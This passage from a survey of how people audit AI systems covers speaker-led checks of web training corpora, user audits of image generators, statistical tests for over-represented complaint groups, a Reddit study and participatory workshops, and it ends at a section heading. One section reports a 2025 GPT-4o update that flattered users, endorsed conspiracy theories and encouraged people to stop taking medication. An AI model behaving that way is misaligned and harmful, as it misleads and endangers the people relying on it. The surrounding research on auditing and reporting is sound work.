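An audit can search a whole corpus for suspicious patterns and have a speaker check only those. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, did this for the 26.5 million Slovak documents in the FineWeb2 collection. An AI agent looked for patterns in the records attached to each document, such as its web address, and a native speaker then labelled samples without knowing which pattern they came from. The largest problem they found was a network of machine-generated pages that made up 5.3 per cent of the documents and 12.3 per cent of the words.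 The agent also found adult spam whose patterns each covered between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent of the corpus, so a random sample of 100 documents would probably have included none of it.

The speaker's labels supported six of the seven patterns the agent had flagged. For the seventh, pages flagged as machine translation, the speaker judged only 1 of 14 to be bad. This check was necessary, but it covered only what the agent had flagged, so it cannot show what the agent missed. The agent was also not clearly the best way to search. When Šuppa and colleagues simply gave the same model 300 documents that the sorting software had classified with the least confidence, it produced more confirmed patterns than any of the agent's runs, at less than half the cost.

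### Whether the inspector must speak the language

Kreutzer and colleagues had no speaker for some languages, so volunteers labelled those using dictionaries and web searches. To test how reliable such labels were, people who did not know a language relabelled lines that a proficient speaker had already judged. For ten languages in the CCAligned dataset, they agreed with the speaker on whether a line was usable 79 per cent of the time. Kreutzer and colleagues call this strong evidence that people can label text well without speaking the language.

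That figure is less impressive than it looks. In Bambara, spoken in Mali, agreement was 96 per cent, but only 6 per cent of the lines were usable, so a person who rejected every line unread would have scored about 94. In Javanese the non-speaker scored 92, and rejecting every line would have scored 95. Across the ten languages, giving every line the more common verdict for its language would have scored about 67 per cent. Agreement was lower still when all six labels were used. The paper gives an average of 66 per cent, although the ten languages it lists average about 54. Non-speakers can evidently recognise a corpus that is mostly junk, which was the audit's main aim, but they are much less reliable on individual lines.

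Some faults in training data are hard to spot without knowing the language. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, describes Kikuyu reviewers separating corrupted spellings from accent marks that belong in the word. Someone who didn't know Kikuyu could easily have deleted both when cleaning the text.

Even auditors who speak the language can report only the problems that their labels cover. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) classified the pages in the Yiddish part of mC4, largely by web address, with manual checks. Known Yiddish sources supplied 42 per cent of the pages. At least 30 per cent were machine translations, and 22 per cent were in Hebrew, which uses the same alphabet. Auditors using the labels in *Quality at a Glance* would be able to flag the Hebrew, but they would have no label for machine-generated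 text in the right language, a gap that Kreutzer and colleagues acknowledge.

### Newer collections

Before release, some dataset builders now have speakers of a language inspect the data in that language. For *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), native or fluent speakers labelled at least 200 documents in each of 22 languages, and nine people thanked in *FineWeb2* (2025) examined the part in their own language. However, the 22 HPLT languages were those that members of the HPLT team happened to speak, and the smallest languages are the least likely to have a speaker on such a team.

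*Language Varieties of Italy* (2022) applied the 2021 labels to a newer release of OSCAR and found severe problems in the data for the country's minority languages. In *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) examined data in Lombard, an endangered language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland. They had a native speaker label 100 examples from each Lombard corpus they could find. Only 1 per cent of the sample from NLLB, a translation collection said to contain 8.7 million Lombard–English pairs, was usable. The figure was 12 per cent for HPLT 3.0 and 7 per cent for CulturaX, both recent collections. For small collections curated by people, it was mostly between 72 and 100 per cent.

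The CulturaX figure depends on whether boilerplate counts as usable text. The other 93 lines were boilerplate, nearly all of it written by bots for Wikipedia pages about towns and stations. Signoroni and Rychlý exclude boilerplate, but Kreutzer and colleagues counted it, and under their rule the same 100 lines would have scored 100 per cent. The figures for NLLB and HPLT are nearly the same under both rules, so the conclusion that newer collections still fail Lombard speakers is sound.

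The speaker came from Brescia, in the east of the region, and the audit also recorded which spelling systems the text used. Even the clean, curated corpora contained little writing in the eastern varieties. A count of correct lines would not have shown this, because every line was good Lombard.

Much of the trouble begins with the software that guesses which language a text is in. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested this software in a larger community project. More than 80 people marked which parts of web pages were in their languages, often at online events held with regional research groups, and anyone who labelled at least 100 documents could become an author of the paper. The resulting dataset has 373,230 lines in 109 languages. GlotLID, the tool with the widest coverage, scored 96.5 out of 100 on clean, professionally translated text but 68.6 on these lines,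 counting only languages it is meant to recognise.

Two or more people labelled about one line in eight, and their labels conflicted on only 3.2 per cent of those lines, mostly over which kind of Arabic a line was in. This suggests the labels are reliable, but the project could not cover every language. Existing tools chose the pages, so text that no tool recognised seldom reached anyone who could read it, and some volunteers ran out of documents.

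Communities can avoid that dependence by making the data themselves. For *Oral to Web* (2026), 77 speakers of 41 languages of Bangladesh recorded speech, and 43 other people from the same communities checked that the recordings were accurate and natural. Each community then reviewed the finished dataset for its language and was asked to accept it. Speakers therefore had more control than the volunteers of 2021, who could only report on collections that were already public.

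### From flawed data to a harmful answer

A corpus full of junk is a vulnerability, but showing that it caused harm takes further evidence. If the tenants' association discovered that the Polish text behind the housing chatbot was mostly machine-translated spam, it would have a plausible explanation for the wrong answer given to the Polish-speaking tenant. It would still have to show that the chatbot's model had learned from that corpus, that cleaner text would have changed the answer, and that the answer cost her money.

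Most research on this chain concerns the middle link. Kreutzer and colleagues compared their data quality scores with the performance of a translation model trained on two of the collections and on similar data. Across 21 languages, translation into English tended to be better for languages with a larger share of usable data, with a rank correlation of 0.44 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The amount of data correlated more strongly with performance, at 0.66. For translation out of English, the correlation with quality fell to 0.32, which could easily be due to chance with so few languages.

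A better test is to train the same kind of model on raw and on cleaned data. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) used software to remove text in the wrong script and duplicated articles from every Wikipedia except the English one, which cut the number of articles by 29 per cent. Models trained on the remaining articles mostly did as well as models trained on the full set, or better, and the gains were largest for the worst editions. Katz and colleagues trained a Yiddish model on a cleaner corpus, and it beat open models of similar size. But their corpus also had about three times as many words as mC4's Yiddish, so the result doesn't show whether quality or quantity made the difference. Both studies measured how well models handle language, not whether the models' errors harmed anyone.

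For image data, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing a link with harmful model behaviour. LAION-400M is a public set of some 400 million captioned web images. For more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", the researchers measured how often pictures captioned with the word showed women. They then measured how strongly CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, linked the same word to women or men. In a linear model, the share of women in the pictures predicted 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in CLIP's associations. Results were similar for the image generator Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a related dataset. This is strong evidence of a connection, but showing causation would require retraining a model on rebalanced pictures, which the researchers did not attempt. Their results for race were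 inconclusive.

The people in the pictures had no part in that audit. Software assigned a perceived gender and race to almost 200 million figures. When two people checked 648 images, their agreement on race, corrected for chance, was only 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Girrbach and colleagues concede that people are best placed to identify themselves. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) takes a similar view and has communities rate how they are represented, but in AI-generated pictures rather than in training data.

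### Datasets that outsiders cannot open

All these inspections relied on released data, and companies that sell AI models generally do not publish their training data. A speaker of Lombard can read a sample of CulturaX but cannot get 100 random lines from the training data of a commercial chatbot. The data access requests that Uber's drivers used would not help, because they cover only information about the person who asks. The amount of detail released also matters, since several of the Slovak faults were visible only because FineWeb2 publishes detailed records about each document.

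Auditors may also lose access to data, or never have it. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note that researchers may no longer use JW300, the collection with the false sign languages, and that the makers of several popular language identification tools never released their training data. LAION distributes the web addresses of images instead of the images themselves, and by September 2022 about 9 per cent of the images could not be retrieved.

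Communities sometimes restrict access to their own data. The organisations behind *Oral to Web* chose to publish, but those that supplied image libraries for *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* decide who may use them and on what terms. An outside auditor would need their permission, which makes the work harder to check but also gives the organisations a kind of control over their pictures that the people pictured in LAION-400M never had.

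## Users' own tests and reports, and how they can be combined

Anyone with an account can test a commercial chatbot, even though outsiders cannot read its training data. In user auditing, people probe a live system from their own experience and record what they find. The carer whose hours change every week could give the housing chatbot her own income, then a salaried neighbour's, and write down where the answers differ. She needs no records from the office and already knows which circumstance to vary. It is harder to draw conclusions from many people's notes together, because each person chose what to try and whether to report it.

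In 2022, Lam and colleagues presented IndieLabel, an early tool that let people without technical training audit software that classifies text. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* as evidence that users' audits can reveal clusters of shared problems, some of them previously unknown, and real disagreements between users over what counts as a problem.

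### Forty-five students and an image generator

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a newer tool for auditing text-to-image generators. They first watched 11 people, aged 18 to 80, look for bias in one of these generators. All of them struggled to explain what was harmful and why, even when they sensed that something was off. One participant compared images of "rich people" and "poor people" and saw that the poor people were all dressed in the same style, but was unsure how to describe the problem.

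WeAudit therefore shows the pictures from two prompts side by side. Users fill in a form describing what they observed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the pictures would look like without the problem. They can also browse 50 examples from experts' audits and see which groups and harms other people have reported on.

In the main study, 45 students at a US university tested the image generator Stable Diffusion. The study lasted three weeks, including 40 minutes of organised auditing, after which 17 students chose to keep discussing their findings in an online forum. The students filed 164 reports in total. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to pictures of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Another report compared the prompt "white american house", which produced huge houses, with "african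 american house", which produced small, dark ones.

About three-quarters of the reports compared prompts this way. Deng and colleagues think the side-by-side view may have helped students notice harms. This is plausible, but no group worked without it, so the study can't show how much difference it made.

Such comparisons can also mislead, because the generator draws different pictures each time. One student mentioned six pictures for a prompt. If the generator draws women half the time for each of two prompts, two sets of six pictures will still differ by three or more women in about 15 per cent of comparisons. The students explored an average of five sets of prompts for every report they filed, and in five comparisons the chance of at least one gap that large is about 55 per cent. A single report is therefore good evidence of what those pictures showed, but weak evidence that the generator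 treats the two prompts differently. Anyone who has the prompts can check by generating a few hundred more pictures.

The students' reports also clustered around a few groups and types of harm. Of the 205 labels they chose for affected groups, 69 per cent were race or gender, and more than half of their labels for types of harm were stereotyping. Nobody combined education with disability, or sexual orientation with age. The experts' examples probably contributed to this. Students who viewed more examples filed more reports per prompt (a correlation of 0.77), but many of those reports were close variations on what they had just seen. One student opened an example about "professional" and "unprofessional" hairstyles and immediately reported on "professional" and "unprofessional" head shots. However, 12 of the 45 students said the display of neglected topics had led them to try something less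 explored.

### What practitioners made of the reports

Deng and colleagues then paid 84 people on a crowdwork site to check the reports. On average, 80 per cent of the checkers said they could understand why the reporter found the pictures harmful. This measures how clear the reports were, since a checker could understand a complaint and still disagree with it. The survey also did not require checkers to rerun the prompts. In a few cases, every member of the research team understood the harm but most checkers did not. The researchers suspect that these reports came from people whose communities were poorly represented among the checkers. A majority vote would have excluded these reports, even though user auditing is meant to contribute reports of this kind.

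Ten people who evaluate generative AI in industry, mostly at large US companies, read the reports and the checkers' verdicts. All ten found the reports useful, especially the answers about why an output was harmful and to whom. They also liked a box that reporters could tick if the harm concerned their own identity, because it made reports more credible without asking for detailed personal data. Some wanted a severity scale. They also expected free-text reports to be hard to analyse in large numbers, and dozens of the 164 were already difficult to interpret.

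Several practitioners said they would prioritise findings that surprised other users, and one explained that these were likely to attract attention on Twitter. Deng and colleagues worry that this serves the company's reputation more than the people affected. Prioritising surprise would also favour harms that look striking in a picture. The reports concerned somebody else's product, so the practitioners were imagining how they might use the tool, and their enthusiasm is not evidence that a report would lead to a repair.

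### Reports without a denominator

Participants in an earlier study of user auditing were unsure whether what they had seen was a harm without knowing how others had fared. Combining reports can help, but a count of reports doesn't show how many people were harmed, or out of how many users. Suppose 60 claimants complain that the housing chatbot wrongly turned them away. If half of the people harmed complain, the chatbot has harmed 120 people, and if one in a hundred does, it has harmed 6,000. Some of the 60 may also be mistaken about the rules. Unlike the files that Uber's drivers obtained, a complaints form leaves out the experiences that went well.

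Some ways of combining reports do not need a denominator. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that grouped similar comments from clinicians about an AI note-taker, and found types of error that could affect patients' safety. The hospital could then see which errors to look for, but not how often they happened. Other reporting systems barely combine their reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau concentrates on settling complaints one by one, passing each to the bank concerned, which has to reply. Academics have found troubling trends by analysing those complaints together.

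### A test for over-represented groups

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a way to learn something about rates of harm from reports alone. Their test checks whether a group submits a larger share of the reports than expected for its size, but it does not estimate how many people a system harms.

The tester first lists the groups, which may overlap, and finds each one's share of the population that deals with the system. Suppose Polish speakers are 10 per cent of the housing chatbot's users. The tester then chooses an over-representation factor, β (beta), which sets how far a group's share of the reports must exceed its share of users to cause concern. If β is 1.75, the tester looks for evidence that Polish speakers send more than 17.5 per cent of the reports.

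Reports arrive over time, and a tenants' association would want to know about a problem as soon as possible. However, an ordinary statistical test repeated after every report will sooner or later flag a group by chance. A sequential test avoids this by setting a bar that allows for repeated checking. In the simplest version, the association counts the group's reports and raises the alarm when the count reaches

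β*pt* + *C*√(2.07*t* ln(*g*(2 + log₂*t*)²/α)),

where *p* is the group's share of the population, *t* is the number of reports so far, *g* is the number of groups and α is the accepted chance of ever flagging any group wrongly. The first term is the number of reports expected from a group exactly at the limit. The second is an allowance for luck. In the strict version *C* is ½. A quicker, approximate version uses a smaller *C*, but its guarantee holds only in the long run, so it needs a minimum number of reports before it can raise an alarm.

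Suppose the association monitors 20 groups and accepts a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm. After 400 reports, the expected number at the limit is 70 and the allowance is about 46, so the strict test would flag Polish speakers if they had filed at least 116 reports, or 29 per cent. After 4,000 reports, they would need to have filed at least 848, or about 21 per cent. The allowance grows more slowly than the number of reports, so proportionally smaller excesses become detectable as reports accumulate.

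Testing many groups creates more chances for a false alarm. A Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the accepted chance of a false alarm among the groups, so each of the 20 gets 0.5 per cent. This raises the threshold only slightly because the number of groups, *g*, appears inside a logarithm. If the association tested Polish speakers alone, the threshold at 400 reports would be 109 instead of 116.

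A third version works like a series of bets, starting with an imaginary stake of £1 for each group. Each report from the group increases its stake and every other report reduces it, by amounts that depend on earlier reports. If the group's true share of reports is no more than β times its share of the population, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches £200 is at most 1 in 200. With 20 groups, raising the alarm at £200 therefore keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 10 per cent.

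### From a share of reports to a risk

An excess of reports from a group could mean that it suffers more harm or only that its members complain more. Dai and colleagues separate the two by comparing reports with cases of harm. A group's share of the reports divided by its share of the population gives its reporting rate relative to the average. This equals the group's risk of harm multiplied by its number of reports per case of harm, both also relative to the average. If the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of the population, and it files at most *b* times the average number of reports per case of harm, then its risk is at least β/*b* times the average.

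In the worked case, no group files more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per case of harm, and one group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the population. That group's risk of harm is therefore at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, times the average. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claimants are Polish speakers. The chatbot harms 100 claimants, including 14 Polish speakers, so Polish speakers are harmed at 1.4 times the average rate. Claimants file 40 reports, or 0.4 per case of harm, and Polish speakers file seven of them, or 0.5 per case. Polish speakers therefore account for 17.5 per cent of reports and 10 per cent of claimants, a ratio of 1.75.

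However, the same seven reports could have come from only ten harmed Polish speakers who were more willing to complain, in which case Polish speakers' risk would be exactly average. The 40 reports can't distinguish the two situations, so anyone using the formula has to assume a value for self-selection, *b*, or measure it in another way. The formula helps because people who disagree about the conclusion can say which value of *b* they dispute.

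A second formula gives a lower bound on the share of a group that suffers harm. The bound is (β − *f*) / (*h* − *f*), where *h* is the reporting rate among the group's harmed members and *f* is the rate among its unharmed members, both as multiples of the population's average reporting rate. If *h* is 2 and *f* is 1, at least half the members of a group flagged at β = 1.5 have suffered harm. The formula requires even stronger assumptions, because neither rate appears in the reports.

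### Vaccine reports and mortgage refusals

The researchers tried the tests on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine side effects. Patients can choose whether to report to it, while manufacturers and health professionals are required to. Later studies had established that the risk was highest in young men. The researchers divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and fed in the reports in the order they had arrived.

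All the versions flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The table shows how many reports they needed and the date in 2021 when the alarm would have sounded.

| β | Approximate count | Betting test | Strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 34 (22 February) | 61 (23 March) | 69 (28 March) |
| 2.5 | 49 (10 March) | 69 (28 March) | 74 (31 March) |
| 3.0 | 70 (30 March) | 80 (5 April) | 111 (20 April) |

It took 241 to 612 reports for the tests to flag boys aged 12 to 17, largely because regulators did not authorise the vaccine for those aged 12 to 15 until May. The order in which reports arrived also affected how quickly the tests flagged a group. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times and tested at β = 2, the approximate count flagged some group within 100 reports in all 100 runs, the betting test did so in about 80, and the strict count in about 20.

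The result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which illness to examine. People running a real monitoring system would have had to pick myocarditis out of many possible side effects, although doctors' published case studies might have pointed them to it. The test also compares each group's share of reports only with its share of the vaccinated population. If young men get myocarditis more often than other people anyway, they would be over-represented in the reports even if the vaccine had no effect. Existing monitoring systems usually compare reports with the historical rate of an illness, which is a better way to test whether the vaccine is causing it.

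The mortgage test was harder. In 2021, The Markup found that US lenders refused applicants of some races more often than other applicants whose finances looked similar. Dai and colleagues took 2019 data on 183,000 applicants to three large lenders, sorted them into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Nobody had filed reports, so the researchers simulated them under three assumptions about who would complain. The table shows the betting test's averages over 100 random orders.

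| Who reports a refusal | Reports needed at β = 1.2 | Flagged group's true relative risk | Reports needed at β = 1.8 | Flagged group's true relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mainly people in financial trouble | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

Because the researchers had the full data, they could check whether a flagged group had been harmed more than average. It usually had, even when most reports came from people whose refusals did not count as harm. The average true risk was at least 1.47 times the norm in every version and setting that raised an alarm, except one where it was 1.05. The approximate count, which needed the fewest reports, tended to flag groups that had suffered less, so a quick alarm does not indicate serious harm. Alarms were slowest when the people reporting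 had the best grounds for complaint.

The choice of β also greatly affects how many reports are needed. Raising it from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number needed in the betting test by 11 to 26. At β = 1.8, the strict count raised no alarms within 40,000 reports when most reports came from people with healthy finances. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it, which their method allows without invalidating the statistics.

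### Where the test breaks down

The guarantee against false alarms applies to the share of reports, and any conclusion about harm still depends on reporting rates. When every refused applicant in the mortgage simulation reported, no one was more inclined to complain than anyone else, but one group still filed 2.3 times as many reports per case of harm as the average, because more of its refusals involved people with weak finances. The highest β in the experiment allowed for a ratio of only 1.5. The formula could not have guaranteed that this group faced any excess risk.

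Under-reporting has the opposite effect. If Polish speakers face twice the average risk but are half as likely to report it, perhaps because the complaints form is in English, their share of the reports will match their share of claimants and the test will not flag them. The test would also miss a chatbot that gave wrong answers equally often to everyone, since no group would stand out. A test that flags no group is therefore weak evidence of safety, as is a red team exercise that finds nothing. To check the reporting rates, the association could run a separate study that asks a random sample of claimants whether the chatbot had turned them away and whether they had complained.

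Flagging a small group takes far more reports than flagging a large one. In the example with 20 groups and β at 1.75, the strict test would typically flag a group that makes up 10 per cent of users and sends 30 per cent of the reports after about 330 reports. A group that makes up 1 per cent of users and sends 3 per cent of the reports is just as over-represented, but flagging it would take about 36,000 reports, more than many local complaints systems will ever receive. The test also cannot examine groups that the data do not identify. VAERS reports do not record race or ethnicity, for example, so the vaccine test could not examine racial or ethnic groups.

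The test also assumes that each report is an independent draw from the same pool, though Dai and colleagues say variants of the method can relax this. Coordinated reports are a harder problem. Suppose 40 of the first 400 reports come from Polish speakers, exactly their share. If an appeal on a community page then led them to send about 100 more in one evening, that would be enough to set off the alarm. Dai and colleagues list gaming and "review bombing", in which crowds flood a site with hostile reviews, among the serious risks of any reporting system.

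The appeal may still be honest. All of those reports might describe real refusals, and helping people to complain is part of a tenants' association's job. Such outreach uncovers harms that would otherwise go unreported, but it also raises the group's reporting rate, which makes that rate weaker evidence of the group's relative risk. The association could record which reports followed the appeal and run the test with and without them.

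### Posts that nobody asked for

Many people who never see a complaints form write about AI on social media. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. The company withdrew the update about a week later. The posts worked as evidence because the fault was widespread and easy to demonstrate. Dai and colleagues point out that the examples were also funny or shocking enough to spread, and that an undramatic failure affecting a small group might never get such attention.

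A large collection of posts can reveal slower changes. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum from December 2022 to November 2025. Software identified recurring topics without a preset list, and a language model then labelled each post. The researchers tracked each topic's share of the posts and checked whether the trend changed around new model releases.

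Posts about using ChatGPT for mental-health support, and about becoming emotionally attached to it, began to rise almost immediately after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. The researchers built a monitoring method that uses only the posts available at each date, and it detected the rise by October 2024, about six months before an update that made GPT-4o more flattering turned its behaviour into a public controversy. They designed the method knowing what had happened, so a better test will be whether it detects the next unexpected trend.

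This rise was measured in posts, which Dai and colleagues call a highly imperfect proxy for what all users experience. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated. People also post what they think is worth posting, which changes as a product becomes familiar. Among posts asking for help, the share asking how to use ChatGPT fell from 61 to 26 per cent over the period, while the share complaining that it was not working as expected rose from 17 to 32 per cent.

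A topic's share can grow even without new posts about it. If 10 posts in 100 are about emotional support and half of the other 90 disappear, the share rises from 10 to 18 per cent. Posts about basic use and about applications such as programming did decline, so this could account for some of the increase. A gradual decline in other topics is less able to explain a change of direction just after a model's release, but the researchers do not claim that GPT-4o caused the change.

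In a 2025 study, however, OpenAI found that only 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship and social or emotional matters. Both findings can be true, because a small share of messages could still involve many people, and those people may have more reason to write about their use than someone who used ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet. Neither figure measures harm, since a post about seeking comfort from a chatbot may describe a good experience.

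### Who counts as the public

Jessica Dai, lead author on the reporting test and the Reddit study, returned to the problem of the denominator in *Who is the public?* (2026), after a workshop in Berkeley that August. Dai distinguishes between a system's users, people who take part in studies or polls, and anyone who wants to report. Each group leaves out people another would include.

Users' conversations show what people do with a system, but seldom why they did it or what happened next. They also leave out people who don't use the system. Researchers who recruit participants can ask about these things, but in a more artificial setting. They also have to consider who accepts the work. Dai notes that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states. She trusts polls only for coarse judgments, though these can be informative. One poll discussed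 at the workshop found that AI experts and users of the chatbot Claude were mostly positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was mostly negative. In an open reporting system, people come forward with a problem before any researcher has chosen them or the question.

Anyone using the reporting test has to make this choice, because the test needs a population share for every group. Suppose Polish speakers make up 4 per cent of the housing chatbot's users but 8 per cent of the people entitled to rent support, because many of them gave up on the chatbot or never tried it. If they send 12 per cent of the reports, that is three times their share of users but only one and a half times their share of the people entitled. With β set at 1.75, the test would eventually flag them if the shares are based on users, but should not if they are based on entitlement, however many reports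 arrived.

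## Workshops and participatory design sessions

A carer whose claim was refused after she guessed her monthly income might not complain if she thought the refusal was her own fault, and a test that counts complaints would then miss her. A participatory design session could reveal the problem, because other claimants might realise that they had guessed too. The session would produce conversation, sketches and worksheets instead of logs, and its organisers would make many choices before any of this became a published finding.

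### From the invitation to the published theme

*RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 AI projects that involved outside participants. Researchers usually recruited the participants, most often through organisations, and many projects left out details of how. Without these details, readers can't tell who was never invited or who declined.

Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, documented their recruitment unusually well. To study how image generators depict South Asia, they advertised for participants through academic mailing lists, cultural institutions and their own contacts. They received 219 replies, invited 52 people and paid each of the 36 who took part the local equivalent of $300. Participants had to speak English, and the researchers acknowledge that the group may largely reflect the urban upper class.

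Organisers then choose what participants will examine. The South Asian participants suggested prompts, but the researchers reworded them, generated the pictures and selected which ones to show. They changed "A day in Lahore" to "People spending their day in Lahore" because the first version might produce pictures of daylight. This made good use of the participants' time but removed a failure that ordinary users could run into. Because the researchers controlled the pictures, they call their study "community-centered rather than participatory".

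During the session, small groups usually discuss the cases, fill in a worksheet and report back to everyone. Evidence is easily lost at this stage. If a group is allowed to present only its top three findings, the fourth stays on the worksheet, and a member's disagreement may not be recorded at all. If the facilitator summarised the carer's story as "form is confusing", the notes would not show that she had guessed high and been refused because of it.

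Afterwards, researchers code the notes by labelling each passage by topic and grouping the labels into themes. In the Hawai'i study of AI and culture in schools, Zhao and colleagues had recordings of three workshops and only written notes of the fourth. Three researchers coded everything separately and settled their differences by discussion. All three were outsiders to Hawaiian culture, but the full team of nine could comment on the themes, and it included two Native Hawaiians.

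### Sixteen people and four imagined systems

*Queering the Audits* is based on a 90-minute session that Queer in AI, a network of queer researchers, held at the EurIPS conference in 2025. The 16 participants were queer people who worked in AI research or policy but had no formal training in auditing. The organisers divided them into four groups and gave each a scenario that suited its expertise: a therapy chatbot for queer youth, a free chatbot that shows adverts based on what users confide, a filter that removes "sexually explicit" images, and the job of labelling hateful material to train such filters.

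Each group sorted harms into four categories that other researchers had devised for risks to children online. Content covers what a system produces or removes, conduct covers the behaviour it encourages or makes possible, contact covers the connections it creates or breaks, and contract covers the terms it imposes. The groups spent 30 minutes applying these categories to five stages in a system's life, from defining the problem to evaluating the result. They then had ten minutes to choose their main findings for the plenary.

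| Scenario | Content | Conduct | Contact | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | Answers that treat queer identity as an illness | Companies offer unproven tools to people in crisis | Chatbot replaces professional care | Privacy terms that users cannot understand |
| Chatbot with adverts | Casino adverts for people who mention a gambling problem | Advertisers exploit confidences | Users drift away from supportive communities | Intimate data as the price of access |
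| Image filter | Removal of queer bodies regardless of context | Creators censor themselves | Online communities break up | No effective way to contest a removal |
| Labelling work | Constant exposure to anti-queer hatred | Labellers mark drag or queer health advice as harmful | Secrecy agreements cut workers off from support | Low pay and no safe way to complain |

All four groups traced harms to the way developers had defined the problem and collected the data. The group with the image filter, for instance, asked who had defined "sexually explicit", a decision made before any training. Participants concluded that an audit of outputs alone would miss such causes. They also thought the chatbot might do more good than harm for a young person who cannot safely see a supportive therapist.

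*Queering the Audits* acknowledges that the groups may have agreed because they shared a worksheet, and the worksheet's wording makes this more plausible. Its image-filter scenario stated that the filter disproportionately targeted queer creators, and its labelling scenario mentioned psychological harm and low pay, so participants can't be credited with discovering those harms. They also had no working system to try, which made it hard to find faults in particular outputs and easier to talk about early decisions.

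The findings that the organisers had not supplied are more informative. One is that queer labellers in countries hostile to queer people may be unable to explain their distress to anyone without putting themselves in danger. Researchers could investigate this mechanism by interviewing workers.

Many of the figures in the results come from earlier research, including a review of 160 chatbot studies which found that only 16 per cent had tested whether the chatbot worked clinically. These figures make the participants' concerns more plausible, but they did not come from the workshop. The organisers did not run any other kind of audit on the same systems, so they admit they cannot show that a technical audit would have missed these harms. They present the session as a proof of concept.

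### What teachers in Hawai'i noticed

Public schools in Hawai'i have to teach Hawaiian language and culture, so teachers there have a practical reason to check AI-generated content about both. In March 2025, Zhao and colleagues held four one-hour workshops at two elementary schools on O'ahu. They showed 22 educators outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini, including an answer about Captain Cook, a maths puzzle about picking pineapples and a picture of a modern Hawaiian classroom. The educators reported five kinds of misrepresentation.

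Some outputs were wrong. When one teacher asked ChatGPT to organise traditional stories for the school year, it mixed up two stories about the hero Māui. Others were shallow. Teachers complained that AI kept bringing up pineapples, a crop associated with the colonisation of the islands, when taro would have meant more to their pupils. They also found that its accounts of history favoured the US government's view and left out that of Queen Lili'uokalani, Hawai'i's last monarch. The classroom pictures seemed to show only Polynesian children, although one teacher estimated that about 30 per cent of the pupils at the school were white. AI also tended to present Hawaiian culture as something from the past, and one group said the "modern" classroom looked like the 1980s.

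Participants did not all notice the same things. Some in the second workshop saw nothing biased in the pineapple puzzle. Participants there also had not heard of the *'ohe kāpala*, a bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, which the AI had drawn wrongly.

The teachers also designed tools for checking AI output. In the first two workshops they sketched as many ideas as they could, and in the other two they developed some of them into storyboards. One tool would show whose perspectives an answer included or left out. Another would put a bright warning on doubtful passages and let pupils add their own. A third would identify an answer's sources.

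### Tracing the genealogy of a source

Teachers in the fourth workshop wanted the third tool to let them trace a source's genealogy as well as see a citation. By genealogy they meant who wrote the source, who taught the writer and who taught that teacher. One participant asked, "Who was their kumu?", using the Hawaiian word for a teacher. A Hawaiian proverb can have several sound interpretations, so whether to trust one depends on who gave it.

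A test score could not have shown this finding. Suppose a developer asks a chatbot to explain 100 proverbs and marks its answers against a reference list. A score of 95 would show that the chatbot usually agrees with whoever wrote the list, but a teacher could not tell from the score whose interpretations the chatbot had given. A sound explanation from a different line of teachers would lose marks. Adding links to sources would not solve this, since participants described Hawaiian-language newspapers whose content was at odds with Hawaiian culture.

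After the session, a good answer from a chatbot would also have to give the lineage of its sources. A developer could measure how often a chatbot does this, but would probably never have thought to try without the teachers. However, the idea came from a single workshop of six teachers in a Hawaiian-language immersion programme. It shows that some teachers need this information, but doesn't establish that most would ask for it.

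The teachers' discussion also showed that the remedy would be difficult to carry out, because somebody would have to maintain the record of sources and teachers, and some participants already avoided putting their materials online for fear that hostile people would misuse them. One workshop wanted state education officials to oversee the tool, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school. Zhao and colleagues had planned a general-purpose auditing tool, but after the workshops they instead proposed a design that a community would host and control itself.

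### From focus groups to measured rates

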